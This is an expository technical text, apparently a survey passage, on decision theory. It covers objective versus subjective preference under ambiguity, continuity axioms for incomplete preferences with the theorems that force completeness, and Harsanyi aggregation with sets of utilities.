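For constant acts, unambiguous and ordinary preference coincide. If x is at least as good as y, independence among lotteries makes the mixture of x and h at least as good as the mixture of y and h in each state. Monotonicity then makes the first mixture, taken as a whole act, at least as good as the second. So the two orders share a utility by construction. Their Proposition 4 also shows that the unambiguous order is a monotone preorder satisfying full independence, and that it is the largest part of the original order to do so, in that it contains every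 other order within the original that satisfies full independence. In a 1996 conference talk, Klaus Nehring had suggested using this largest part to model perceived ambiguity.

By Proposition 5, unambiguous preference follows the unanimity rule with the utility u and a unique closed, convex set of probabilities. If a person follows the maxmin rule, this is the same set that the maxmin rule uses. In the example, the maxmin rule prefers a sure 0.4 to the bet (1, 0), which is worth 0.3. Mixing each evenly with (0, 1) turns the bet into a sure 0.5 and the sure 0.4 into (0.2, 0.7), whose lowest expected utility is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. The ranking reverses, so the preference for the sure 0.4 was not unambiguous. This agrees with the unanimity rule, which left the pair unranked.

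Proposition 6 shows that one person perceives at least as much ambiguity as another, in the sense defined earlier, exactly when the two share a utility and the first person's set of probabilities contains the second's. Proposition 7 shows that a person perceives no ambiguity, meaning that their unambiguous order equals their ordinary one, exactly when they satisfy full independence and so use a single probability.

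Gilboa and colleagues use these results in their own proof of Theorem 3. Since the objective order satisfies full independence and lies within the subjective order, it also lies within the unambiguous part of the subjective order. An order that ranks more pairs unanimously has a smaller set of probabilities, so the subjective set lies inside the objective one. Caution then gives the opposite inclusion.

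Observers need only one set of choices to find the derived order, but it can miss ambiguity that a person perceives. Someone who knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 but decides to act on p = 0.6 never violates independence, so the derived order has a single probability and omits the range. The two-order model keeps the range in the objective order and can describe how the person picked 0.6 from it. Ghirardato and colleagues accept that they attribute no ambiguity to people who notice it and disregard it. They also acknowledge the opposite error, in which someone violates independence even when all chances are known and the derived set exaggerates the ambiguity that person perceives.

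### Is Caution too extreme?

If the evidence allows probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, Caution requires the person to choose a sure 0.02 over the bet (1, 0). Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the probabilities as the opinions of experts who advise a government. The government follows the experts when they all agree. Otherwise it judges each policy by the forecast of the expert who is most pessimistic about it, however many other experts disagree.

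Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency and discuss ways to relax it. Someone might use only some of the probabilities in the objective set, or just one. They also suggest that the objective set itself may exclude some probabilities that hard evidence allows, since what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. This softens the conclusion but does not justify Caution, which is just as strict about the remaining probabilities. The objection matters less than it seems for the question of a common utility, because Consistency ensures that the two orders share a utility even without Caution.

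Cerreia-Vioglio replaces Caution with weak caution. Weak caution requires that for each constant act x there is a constant act y, at least as good as x, that is subjectively at least as good as every act that is not objectively at least as good as x. Under Caution, y is x itself. He assumes that there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad lotteries, since otherwise y could always be the best lottery and the axiom would hold trivially. He also assumes uncertainty aversion directly and requires independence only among constant acts. The two orders then share a utility and a set of probabilities, but some probabilities in the set can count as less plausible than others in the subjective order.

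The rule V from the previous section is an example. It assigns each act the lower of two values: its expected utility at p = 0.5, and 0.1 plus its expected utility at p = 0.2. The corresponding objective order uses the probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5. If an act is not objectively at least as good as x, its expected utility is below u(x) at one of these probabilities. The penalty for that probability is at most 0.1, so V assigns the act less than u(x) + 0.1, and a lottery with that utility can serve as y. Caution fails because V assigns 0.3 to (1, 0) and so ranks it above a sure 0.25, although its expected utility at p = 0.2 is 0.2.

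Cerreia-Vioglio also proves that weak caution is as restrictive as Caution if the subjective order satisfies certainty independence. Suppose an act has a lowest expected utility of −1 but is subjectively worth 1. It is not objectively at least as good as a sure 0, so Caution fails. Multiplying its utilities by n gives an act with a lowest expected utility of −n. This act is still not objectively at least as good as a sure 0, but certainty independence makes it worth n. For large n this exceeds any bound y, so weak caution fails too. Under weak caution, a completion can therefore be less pessimistic than maxmin only if its rankings can change when utilities are rescaled.

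Other completions keep certainty independence and give some weight to the best case. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) replaces Caution with a dominance axiom. The person must subjectively prefer f to g whenever f is more secure than g and has more potential. Both terms are defined by how the objective order ranks the acts against constant ones. In effect, f is more secure if its lowest expected utility is higher, and it has more potential if its highest expected utility is higher. The subjective order then values an act at w times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − w) times its highest, with the same u and the same probabilities as the objective order. If w = 0.75, the bet (1, 0) is worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4, the same as the sure 0.4.

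The objective order can distinguish between rules that lead to the same choices. With two states, the rule just described makes the same choices as the maxmin rule with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, since both value (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0.4. However, the rule just described combines a wide range of probabilities with a moderate attitude to ambiguity, while the maxmin rule combines a narrow range with an extreme attitude. With the narrow range, the bet (1, 0) is objectively better than a sure 0.35, but with the wide range the two are unranked.

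The distinction affects what the person should do after learning something. In a three-state example from Frick and colleagues, one description has w = 0.75 and a probability of state 1 between 1/6 and 5/6. The other has w = 1 and a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. In both, states 2 and 3 are equally likely. The two descriptions give the same complete order, and each values a bet on state 1 at 1/3. If the person learns that state 3 is false and updates every probability by Bayes' rule, the first range becomes 2/7 to 10/11 and the bet is worth about 0.44. The second range becomes 1/2 to 4/5 and the bet is worth 0.5. The complete order alone therefore doesn't determine how the person's preferences should change.

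*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) applies Caution to an objective order other than the unanimity rule, an incomplete order based on the lower and upper bounds that simple acts provide for complicated ones. Caution again selects the most pessimistic completion, in which the person values each act at its lower bound. The opposite axiom produces "reckless" preferences, which use the upper bound.

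### New information

The two orders can also keep a common utility as the person learns. Faro and Lefort link the objective order held before learning that an event has occurred to the subjective order held afterwards, using versions of Consistency and Default to Certainty that apply across the two dates. The later order then follows the maxmin rule with the original u and every probability updated by Bayes' rule. The proof shows that the earlier objective order and the later subjective order coincide on constant acts, so news about the state never changes the utility.

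Choices may still be inconsistent over time. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate this with an example about climate change experts, which has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. Suppose the urn contains at least one ball of each colour, and a person will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before learning its exact colour.

A bet on "blue or yellow" has a known 60/90 chance of winning. For a bet on "red or yellow", the chance could be as low as 31/90, so the maxmin rule prefers the first bet. If the person learns that the ball is not yellow, the lowest chance of winning is 1/31 for the first bet and 30/89 for the second, so the preference reverses. If they learn that the ball is yellow, both bets win. Whatever the person learns, they will therefore either regret their original choice or be indifferent about it.

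Bastianello and colleagues avoid the reversal by adding probabilities to the objective set. The larger set combines any original probability of yellow with any original probability of blue given that the ball is not yellow. They prove that both orders keep the same utility. The smallest chance of yellow, 1/90, can now combine with the smallest conditional chance of blue, 1/31. This lowers the minimum chance of "blue or yellow" to about 0.04, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 31/90, so the person prefers "red or yellow" from the start.

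This restores consistency but has a serious drawback, since the person now ignores the known fact that 60 of the balls are blue or yellow. Faro and Lefort instead accept the reversal. They argue that people whose preferences are incomplete, and who use the maxmin rule only when they have to choose, need not be consistent over time. Their position is more convincing for this urn, because the number of red balls is the only thing the person can be sure of.

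### Completeness on constant acts

All these theorems assume that the objective order ranks every constant act. According to Gilboa and colleagues, a proof may start from the person's own statements of preference as well as from scientific facts, so a ranking of prizes can be objective even though it is a matter of taste.

The assumption is still a strong one, as Raz's example of the two careers showed. Without it, the objective order has no single utility to compare with v in the lemma.

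Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study orders that may violate both completeness and transitivity when acts are uncertain. They keep both axioms for constant acts, along with independence and the Archimedean axiom. These orders still have a single affine utility on constant acts.

One such order counts f as at least as good as g if its expected utility is at least as high under some probability in the set, whereas the unanimity rule requires this under every probability. This order is complete and contains the unanimity order, so the two share a utility, but it is not transitive. With probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, a sure 0.4 is at least as good as the bet (1, 0), and the bet is at least as good as a sure 0.6, although the sure 0.6 is strictly better than the sure 0.4. Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weaker form of transitivity that forbids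 this kind of chain, in which comparisons through an uncertain act reverse the ranking of two constant acts. So a complete order can share its utility with an incomplete one even if it is not transitive among uncertain acts.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies how to combine the preferences of several people into one social order. Its results are for incomplete orders, but they also apply to people with complete orders that satisfy independence only among constant acts, because each such order contains an incomplete one with the same utility. For people who follow the maxmin rule, the results directly restrict which probabilities society may use. A related paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), does not assume that people's preferences over lotteries are complete, so each person has a set of utilities.

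## Continuity axioms that come apart when preferences are incomplete

The theorems about objective and subjective orders assume mixture continuity for both. The Archimedean axiom could replace it for the complete order but not for the incomplete one, because the unanimity rule violates that axiom.

Suppose again that the probability p of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet (1, 0) is strictly better than a sure 0.3, because their expected utilities are equal at p = 0.3 and the bet's is higher at every larger p. A sure 0.3 is strictly better than a sure 0. The Archimedean axiom therefore requires the bet to remain strictly better than the sure 0.3 when mixed with a small enough chance ε of the sure 0. But the mixture's expected utility is 0.3(1 − ε) at p = 0.3, which is below 0.3, and for small ε it is above 0.3 at p = 0.7, so the mixture and the sure 0.3 are unranked. Gilboa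 and colleagues call their condition Archimedean continuity, yet an order that follows the unanimity rule satisfies the Archimedean axiom only if the set contains a single probability.

### Open and closed sets of differences

As in the proof of the unanimity rule, one can describe an order that satisfies independence by its set of favourable differences, which are all t(x − y) with x ≽ y and t > 0. Sums of favourable differences are also favourable. The difference t(x − y) is strictly favourable if x ≻ y. The continuity axioms are conditions on the edges of the sets of favourable and strictly favourable differences.

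| Condition | Requirement | Meaning for differences |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedean axiom | If x ≻ y ≻ z, then (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε in (0, 1) | The strictly favourable set is open within the space that its own members span |
| Extended Archimedean axiom | If x ≻ y, then for every z, (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε in (0, 1) | The strictly favourable set is open within the space of all differences |
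| Mixture continuity | If εx + (1−ε)y ≻ z for every ε in (0, 1], then y ≽ z | The favourable set is closed |
| Aumann's 1962 condition | If εx + (1−ε)y ≻ z for every ε in (0, 1], then z is not better than y | A limit of strictly favourable differences is never the reverse of a strictly favourable one |

A set is open in this sense if one can move a little way from any member, in any direction, without leaving the set. It is closed if, whenever it contains all of a line segment except an end point, it also contains that end point. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) prove the first three correspondences in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*. They also show that, given independence, the short forms of the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity in the table are equivalent to the usual ones. The only difference between the plain and extended axioms is that the plain one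 requires z to be worse than y, while the extended one also allows z to be unranked against y.

The earlier example of pay and leave shows how openness can hold without closedness, and closedness without openness. The point (0, 0) is a job that pays 50,000 with 25 days of leave. The first coordinate measures the difference in pay from that job in steps of 10,000, and the second measures the difference in leave in steps of five days, so (1, 0) pays 60,000 with 25 days and (0, −1) pays 50,000 with 20 days. A lottery over jobs has the probability-weighted average of their scores.

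One person considers x at least as good as y when both of its scores are at least as high. The differences x − y that this person considers favourable fill a quarter of the plane, including its edges, so the set is closed and mixture continuity holds. The Archimedean axiom fails, however. The job (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), which is better than (0, −1), but a lottery that gives (0, −1) with chance ε and (1, 0) otherwise has average scores of 1 − ε and −ε. Its average leave is below 25 days, so it is unranked against (0, 0) for any positive ε, however small. Similarly, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both better than (0, 0), but (1, 0) is not better than any positive multiple of (0, 1).

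A second person strictly prefers x to y when both of x's scores are higher, and otherwise considers an option at least as good only as itself. If both of x's scores are higher, mixing in a small enough chance of anything else leaves both averages higher, so even the extended Archimedean axiom holds. Mixture continuity fails, because this person prefers (1, ε) to (0, 0) for every positive ε but does not consider (1, 0) at least as good as (0, 0). For the same reason, they do not consider 60,000 with 25 days of leave at least as good as 50,000 with 25 days.

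| x is at least as good as y if they are identical or x has | Archimedean | Extended | Mixture continuity | Aumann's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least as much pay and leave | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| more pay and more leave | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| more pay and at least as much leave | No | No | No | Yes |
| at least as much pay and the same leave | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| more pay, or the same pay and more leave | No | No | No | No |

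All five orders are transitive and satisfy independence. The last, which is lexicographic, is the only one that is complete and the only one that violates Aumann's condition. McCarthy and colleagues note that this condition is weaker than both mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom.

Aumann's condition excludes exactly those orders in which one gain is infinitely larger than another. Let v and w be strictly favourable, and suppose v is better than every multiple of w, so that v − nw is strictly favourable for every n. Dividing by n + 1 gives a point on the segment from v to −w, and these points approach −w as n grows. Every point of the segment except −w is then strictly favourable, so by Aumann's condition w cannot be strictly favourable, a contradiction. Conversely, the same steps in reverse turn any violation of the condition into a pair of gains, one of which exceeds every multiple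 of the other.

When preferences are incomplete, the Archimedean axiom excludes more than preferences that treat one gain as infinitely larger than another. In the first row of the table, extra pay never makes up for lost leave, and extra leave never makes up for lost pay. The person has no rate at which to exchange the two, even though neither gain is infinitely larger than the other.

### Why the two kinds of axiom together force completeness

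David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that the open and closed conditions together rule out incompleteness when the options form a connected space, meaning one that does not split into two disjoint non-empty open sets. His theorem applies to any preorder on such a space with at least one strict preference. If, for every x, the options at least as good as x and those at most as good each form a closed set, and the strictly better options and the strictly worse ones each form an open set, then the preorder is complete. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) describes Schmeidler's article, which is barely more than a page long, as a sharp example of a technical requirement with a conclusion about behaviour.

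To prove it, let x ≻ y and consider the set of options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z. This set is open. Replacing ≻ with ≽ in both conditions gives the same set, because if z ∼ y then x ≻ z, and if z ∼ x then z ≻ y. The set is therefore also closed. In a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space, so every option is better than y or worse than x.

Now suppose z and w are unranked. If z ≻ y, apply the same result to the pair z and y. Since w is not worse than z, it must be better than y, so y is worse than both z and w. The options strictly worse than both form an open set, and the options at most as good as both form a closed set. These two sets are equal, because an option tied with z and at most as good as w would make w ≽ z. The set contains y, so it is the whole space. But it cannot contain z, because z is not worse than itself. If x ≻ z instead, the same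 argument works with the order reversed.

The converse also holds. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) attributes to Khan and Uyanık the result that a space is connected if every such preorder with a strict preference is complete. The theorem applies to lotteries because they can be mixed. In a finite list of sure prizes, every set of options can count as both open and closed, so the conditions exclude nothing. When the options include lotteries, a line of mixtures connects any two of them.

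Juan Dubra used Schmeidler's theorem in 2011 to show that an order on lotteries over a finite set of prizes must be complete if it has at least one strict preference and satisfies independence, mixture continuity and the extended Archimedean axiom. McCarthy and Mikkola extend this result to every convex set of options, including sets of acts with infinitely many states. They prove that, for a preorder that satisfies independence and has at least one strict preference, any two of mixture continuity, the extended Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third.

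With differences, the main step is short. Let v be strictly favourable, and suppose that neither w nor −w is favourable. Move in a straight line from v to w, so that after a fraction t of the way the difference is

d(t) = (1−t)v + tw.

The line starts inside the favourable set and ends outside it. By mixture continuity the set is closed, so there is a last favourable point d(t\*), with t\* below 1. If d(t\*) were strictly favourable, the extended Archimedean axiom would make points slightly further along favourable too, and t\* would not be the last. So d(t\*) must be a tie, which means that −d(t\*) is also favourable. In particular t\* is not 0, because v is not a tie. Rearranging the equation gives

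t\*(−w) = (1−t\*)v + (−d(t\*)).

Both terms on the right are favourable, so −w is favourable, which contradicts the assumption.

The first two people in the job example avoid this conclusion in different ways. Let v = (1, 1) and w = (−1, 2), and move in a straight line from v to w. The halfway point is (0, 1.5). For the first person, this is the last favourable point, and it is strictly favourable. Any point beyond it reduces pay, so the person no longer ranks it. For the second person, every point before (0, 1.5) is favourable but (0, 1.5) itself is not, so there is no last favourable point.

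The theorem needs at least one strict preference. Someone who considers each option at least as good as itself, but ranks no two different options, satisfies all the continuity axioms in the table.

With the plain Archimedean axiom, the proof works only when w is a combination of strictly favourable differences, and preferences can still be incomplete. In McCarthy and Mikkola's example, the fourth row of the last table, the person compares jobs by pay, but only if they offer the same leave. The favourable set is a closed half-line. Without its end point, it is open within the line it spans but not in the plane, because two jobs that differ even slightly in leave are unranked.

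This pattern is the only one possible. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that mixture continuity and the plain Archimedean axiom together make comparability an equivalence relation. The options then fall into classes, and the person can rank two options exactly when they belong to the same class. Aumann claimed in 1962, without proof, that mixture continuity and the extended axiom have this consequence, but his remark seems to have gone unnoticed.

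Such classes describe ordinary indecision poorly. If x and y are unranked, no option can be at least as good as both, since that would put x and y in the same class. But someone who cannot rank a legal career against a musical one can usually imagine a life better than both, and one worse than both. The unanimity rule also allows an option at least as good as two unranked ones, because for any two acts some lottery is at least as good as everything either of them yields. It therefore violates even the plain axiom unless it uses only one probability.

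Karni and Safra replaced independence in Dubra's result with weaker axioms, and Galaabaatar and colleagues removed it altogether. They showed that mixture continuity and an Archimedean axiom that covers unranked options together make even a partly transitive order complete and fully transitive, provided that indifference is transitive and some preference is strict. McCarthy and Mikkola had suggested that their theorem might provide a new argument against independence. The later result greatly weakens that suggestion, because the two continuity axioms rule out incompleteness even without independence.

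### Choosing between the open and the closed condition

Most theories of incomplete preference keep one condition and give up the other, often without discussion, though either choice has drawbacks. Aumann thought the two were "equally plausible", and McCarthy and Mikkola agree when the axioms are considered in the abstract.

The closed condition suits orders based on weak dominance, such as the unanimity rule and first-order stochastic dominance. The latter ranks one lottery over sums of money at least as high as another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given amount. The drawback is what Galaabaatar and colleagues, following Georgios Gerasimou, call fragility. In a fragile order, an arbitrarily small change in the chances can turn a strict preference into no ranking. They prove that every incomplete, transitive and mixture-continuous order with at least one strict preference is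 fragile.

Fewer preferences are fragile than this suggests. When a person judges options by two utilities, a preference is fragile only if the two options tie under at least one of them. Suppose the first utility assigns 10 to the legal career, 11 to the same career with a higher salary and 0 to the musical career, and the second assigns them 0, 1 and 10. The legal and musical careers are unranked, but the higher salary is an improvement under both utilities. Now consider a gamble that gives the musical career with probability ε and the better-paid legal career otherwise. Its value is 11(1−ε) under the first utility and 1 + 9ε under the second, so it is still preferred to the original legal career whenever ε is below 1/11.

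Ties can still cause trouble when prices change. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives an example in which Ann has a budget of 1 to spend on two goods. Her two utilities are q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂, and she considers one bundle at least as good as another when both utilities rank it at least as high. The first good costs 1 and the second costs 1 + 1/n. Spending everything on the first good is acceptable for every n, since any other affordable bundle has a lower value under the first utility. As n grows, the second good's price approaches 1. At a price of exactly 1, one unit of the second good ties with one unit of the first under the first utility and beats it under the second, so spending everything on the first good is no longer acceptable.

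This cannot happen if feasible sets are convex and Ann has finitely many continuous utilities, each of which ranks a mixture of two different bundles strictly above the worse of them. Moving her preferred bundle slightly toward the other one would then break the tie. This remedy does not work for lotteries with affine utilities, because if two lotteries tie under an affine utility, every mixture of them has the same value.

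Authors who keep the open condition usually start from strict preference. Schmeidler did so in 1969, in a model of an economy whose consumers may be unable to compare some bundles. Uyanik and Khan point out that if he had also assumed the closed condition and full transitivity, his consumers would have had complete preferences, and his theorem would have followed from an earlier one by Aumann. Bewley's version of the unanimity rule also starts from strict preference, ranking f strictly above g if f has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

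The open condition has the opposite weakness. Galaabaatar and colleagues call an order flimsy if some unranked pair is a limit of ranked ones. When p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, Bewley's version ranks the bet (1, 0) above a sure 0.29 or 0.299, but does not rank it against a sure 0.3. This is less odd than the second person's inability to prefer 10,000 more pay for the same leave. A theory can avoid that inability by treating such obvious improvements separately.

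If the incomplete order ranks all constant acts, it is complete on those acts, so the two conditions are equivalent there and the choice between them does not affect the shared utility. The open and closed versions of the unanimity rule differ only on acts that tie under some probability in the set.

Another response keeps both conditions but changes how weak preference relates to strict preference. Edi Karni, in work partly with Tsogbadral Galaabaatar, takes strict preference as basic and counts x as weakly preferred to y if everything strictly better than x is also strictly better than y. The second person in the job example strictly prefers an option only if it has more pay and more leave. Any job with more of both than (1, 0) also has more of both than (0, 0), so (1, 0) is now weakly preferred to (0, 0). Under this definition, the second person's weak preference becomes the first person's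 closed order, while their strict preference remains open.

The collapse theorems do not apply, because in them x ≻ y means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Under Karni's definition, (1, 0) is weakly preferred to (0, 0) but not vice versa, and it is still not strictly preferred. This gives the person a sensible judgement about the higher salary but requires a third attitude between strict preference and indifference. The definition also works well only when enough better options exist. If no job can pay more than 100,000, no job is better on both scores than one with that pay and no leave. That job would then count as weakly preferred to every other, including one with the same pay and 30 days of leave.

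Finally, someone who finds both conditions compelling could accept completeness. McCarthy and Mikkola mention this possibility and find it remarkable that excluding infinitesimal differences in value "across the board" should require an axiom as heavily criticized as completeness. But the case against infinitely large or small differences supports only Aumann's condition, which several incomplete orders in the table satisfy. The stronger axioms also require some rate of exchange between any two gains. The dispute over completeness is about whether a rational person must have such a rate, so the argument assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

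### A person with no opinions

Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, found that the Archimedean axiom rules out the least opinionated preference order, which they call vacuous. They work with strict preferences over acts and assume that one outcome, such as winning nothing, is worse than every other. Anyone should then prefer f to g, whatever their opinions about the other prizes or the states, if f gives at least as high a chance as g of every prize other than the worst outcome, in every state, and a higher chance of some such prize in some state. Zaffalon and Miranda call these preferences objective, in a narrower sense than Gilboa and colleagues. A vacuous order contains only objective preferences.

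Suppose there is only one state, and the prizes are a watch and a holiday. Lottery x gives a 40% chance of the holiday and a 20% chance of the watch, y gives a 20% chance of each, and both otherwise give nothing. Then x is objectively better than y, and y is objectively better than nothing. Mixing x with a small chance ε of nothing keeps the holiday more likely than under y, but lowers the chance of the watch to 20% × (1−ε), which is less than under y. Someone with no view about the relative value of the prizes therefore can't rank the mixture against y. This violates the Archimedean axiom, which the vacuous order satisfies only if there is one state and one prize besides the worst outcome.

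That result is awkward for a theory of incomplete preference, which should be able to describe someone who knows nothing yet. Zaffalon and Miranda therefore apply the axiom only to preferences that are not objective. Their weak Archimedean condition says that if f ≻ g is such a preference, then f remains better than g after being mixed with a small enough chance of the worst outcome. The vacuous order satisfies this condition because all its preferences are objective.

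The weak condition also helps when an event may have probability zero. Suppose the evidence allows any p from 0 to 0.7. Under Bewley's rule, the person does not prefer the bet (1, 0) to nothing, because the two are equally good at p = 0. Under the weak condition, the person can prefer the bet, since it gives a better chance of a prize in one state and is no worse in the other. If every such preference had to satisfy the original axiom, every state would need a positive probability. No probability can give positive weight to each of uncountably many states, so the original axiom would exclude models with that many states, which the weak condition allows.

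The assumption of a worst outcome is stronger than it looks. Suppose someone has some strict preferences among ordinary prizes, and we add a new outcome that is worse than every prize. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that the smallest extension of the person's preferences to the new outcome violates even the weak condition. If the person prefers x to y, the condition requires that x with some positive chance ε of the new outcome still be better than y, but the original preferences don't determine ε. Choosing a value adds an opinion about how bad the new outcome is, and a smaller value adds a weaker opinion, so no extension that satisfies the condition is the smallest.

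*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015), a longer earlier version of this work, also argues that the usual Archimedean condition excludes some problems that sets of expected utilities can describe. It proposes a broader condition to cover them.

### Incomplete orders with infinitely large differences

An order can also violate all four conditions in the first table. Suppose a person always prefers the option with the smaller chance of death. When the chances are equal, they consider one option at least as good as another if it has at least as much expected pay and at least as much expected leave. This order is transitive and independent, but it is lexicographic and incomplete. It doesn't rank two options with the same chance of death if one has more expected pay and the other more expected leave. No amount of extra pay makes up for a higher chance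 of death, so the order violates Aumann's condition and therefore the three stronger ones.

Zaffalon and Miranda's theory covers such orders because it works directly with favourable differences, whether the set they form is open, closed or neither. They show that incomplete preferences with a worst outcome are equivalent to coherent sets of desirable gambles, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. A gamble gives an amount of utility, possibly negative, in each case. A coherent set contains every gamble that can gain and cannot lose, but not the gamble that always yields zero. It also contains all sums and positive multiples of its members.

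A set of desirable gambles can represent opinions that no probability can. Suppose a person gives an event B probability zero but would accept a gamble that pays 2 if B occurs and a coin lands heads, and loses 1 if B occurs and the coin lands tails. The gamble's expected utility is zero, the same as not gambling. Bayes' rule cannot update on B because it would divide by zero. But the set still represents the person's preferences given B, through the gambles in it that yield zero whenever B does not occur.

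McCarthy and colleagues propose intermediate axioms that limit how complicated an order's differences in value can be. In their terms, one improvement weakly dominates another if the second is at most a finite multiple of the first. Formally, if x ≽ y and s ≽ t, moving from y to x weakly dominates moving from t to s when αx + (1−α)t ≽ αy + (1−α)s for some α in (0, 1). The Archimedean axiom then requires every strict improvement to weakly dominate every other.

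One weaker axiom, singleton domination, requires only that some improvement weakly dominate all the others. In the first person's order, more pay does not weakly dominate more leave, but a job with more of both weakly dominates every improvement. A still weaker axiom, countable domination, requires only a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is weakly dominated by one on the list. Some orders require agreement among a set of scores. If any two options differ on only finitely many of those scores, the Archimedean axiom holds when there is one score, singleton domination when there are finitely many, and countable domination when there are countably many. Both weaker axioms allow infinitely large differences. For example, singleton domination holds in the order that puts survival first, because a better chance of survival weakly dominates every other improvement.

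### Stronger continuity in exchange for weaker independence

The different forms of mixture continuity agree only because independence runs in both directions, from the ranking of x and y to that of their mixtures with z, and back. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, in a 1998 working paper, assumed only the first direction. In return they strengthened continuity, requiring that for any four lotteries the weights α at which

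αx + (1−α)y ≽ αz + (1−α)w

form a closed set. In ordinary mixture continuity, the lottery on one side stays fixed while α changes. McCarthy and colleagues show that Shapley and Baucells's pair of axioms is equivalent to mixture continuity together with independence in both directions.

To recover the missing direction, suppose that λx + (1−λ)z ≽ λy + (1−λ)z for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Call these two mixtures r and s, and let β = 1/(1+λ). One-directional independence gives

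βr + (1−β)x ≽ βs + (1−β)x and βr + (1−β)y ≽ βs + (1−β)y.

With this β, the right side of the first comparison and the left side of the second are the same lottery, with weight λ/(1+λ) on each of x and y and the rest on z. By transitivity, the first lottery in the chain is at least as good as the last. The first still mixes x with z and the last still mixes y with z, but the weight on x and on y has risen from λ to 2λ/(1+λ).

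Repeating the step from a weight of 1/2 gives 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, approaching 1. The ranking holds at each of these weights, so by Shapley and Baucells's continuity axiom it also holds at 1, where z drops out and the ranking is x ≽ y.

The form of mixture continuity in the first table is too weak for this last step. Suppose the options are chances of winning a prize, and a person prefers a sure win to any smaller chance but is indifferent among all the smaller ones. Mixing the same lottery into two options never reverses a weak preference, so one-directional independence holds. That form of mixture continuity also holds, because no sequence of mixtures can be better than some option and approach a worse one. But if a sure win and a 50% chance are each mixed with the same positive chance of a sure loss, the person is indifferent between the two mixtures. Independence in both directions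 would then require indifference between the sure win and the 50% chance, but the person prefers the sure win. Shapley and Baucells's stronger axiom rules out this preference, because the mixture containing the 50% chance is as good as the one containing the sure win whenever the weight on those options is below 1, but not when it equals 1.

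## Sets of utilities in place of one utility

An incomplete order leaves some lotteries unranked, so it has no single affine utility that a completion could share. Suppose a person is unsure how good the middle of three prizes is. One utility, u₁, assigns 0, 0.2 and 1 to the worst, middle and best prizes, and another, u₂, assigns them 0, 0.8 and 1. The person considers lottery x at least as good as lottery y exactly when x has at least as high an expected utility under both u₁ and u₂.

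For this person, the middle prize is better than a 20% chance of the best prize (and otherwise the worst), worse than an 80% chance, and unranked against any chance in between.

Many completions contain this order. One has a utility that assigns 0, 0.3 and 1 to the prizes, and another has one that assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. These utilities are not positive affine transformations of each other, and only the first ranks a 40% chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, above the middle prize. Containment therefore no longer determines the utility up to unit and zero.

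It still restricts the utility. With three prizes, every affine utility v can be written as au₁ + bu₂ + c, because three numbers are enough to match three values. Moving from a 20% chance of the best prize to the middle prize leaves u₁ unchanged and raises u₂ by 0.6, so it changes v by 0.6b. The person considers this move an improvement, so b cannot be negative. Moving from the middle prize to an 80% chance of the best raises u₁ by 0.6 and leaves u₂ unchanged, so a cannot be negative either. A completion's utility is therefore a sum of u₁ and u₂ with nonnegative weights, plus a constant. A middle value of 0.3 corresponds to weights of 5/6 on u₁ and 1/6 on u₂, and 0.5 corresponds to equal weights. A middle value of 0.1 would need a weight of −1/6 on u₂, so no completion has it.

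### Harsanyi's theorem when people are undecided

This is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with u₁ and u₂ as the individuals and the completion as society. Containment corresponds to the theorem's Pareto condition, which requires society to follow unanimous preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, extend the theorem to individuals and societies that each have a convex set of utilities over finitely many prizes. Under a technical assumption, the Pareto condition holds exactly when every utility in society's set is a nonnegatively weighted sum of one utility from each individual's set, plus a constant.

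If a society has one undecided member and complete social preferences, the sum has only one term. So society's utility must be one of that member's utilities, up to the choice of unit and zero, unless society is indifferent between all lotteries. In the example, the convex set contains every utility with a middle value from 0.2 to 0.8, and a completion is represented by one of them.

When several members are undecided, the weights society uses can depend on which utilities it uses. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, the first individual has a single utility and the second is undecided between two. Society gives the first individual a weight of 3/4 when it uses one of the second individual's utilities and 1/4 when it uses the other. No separate set of weights and set of utilities can describe these social preferences.

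The technical condition excludes cases in which society's utility is only a limit of weighted sums. In one example with four prizes, the first individual has the utility (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the second has a utility (1, s, t, −1−s−t) for every s and t with s² + t² ≤ 1. Society has the utility (1, −1, 1, −1). If t = 0.1 and s is about −0.995, weights of 9 on the first individual and 10 on the second give (1, −0.95, 1, −1.05). If t = 0.01 and s is just above −1, weights of 99 and 100 give (1, −0.995, 1, −1.005). The sums approach society's utility as the weights grow, but none equals it, because equality requires the first two values to cancel. That happens only if s = −1, which forces t = 0 and makes the third value 0 instead of 1. Such cases cannot arise if each individual has only finitely many basic utilities, or if the individuals agree sufficiently about at least one pair of lotteries.

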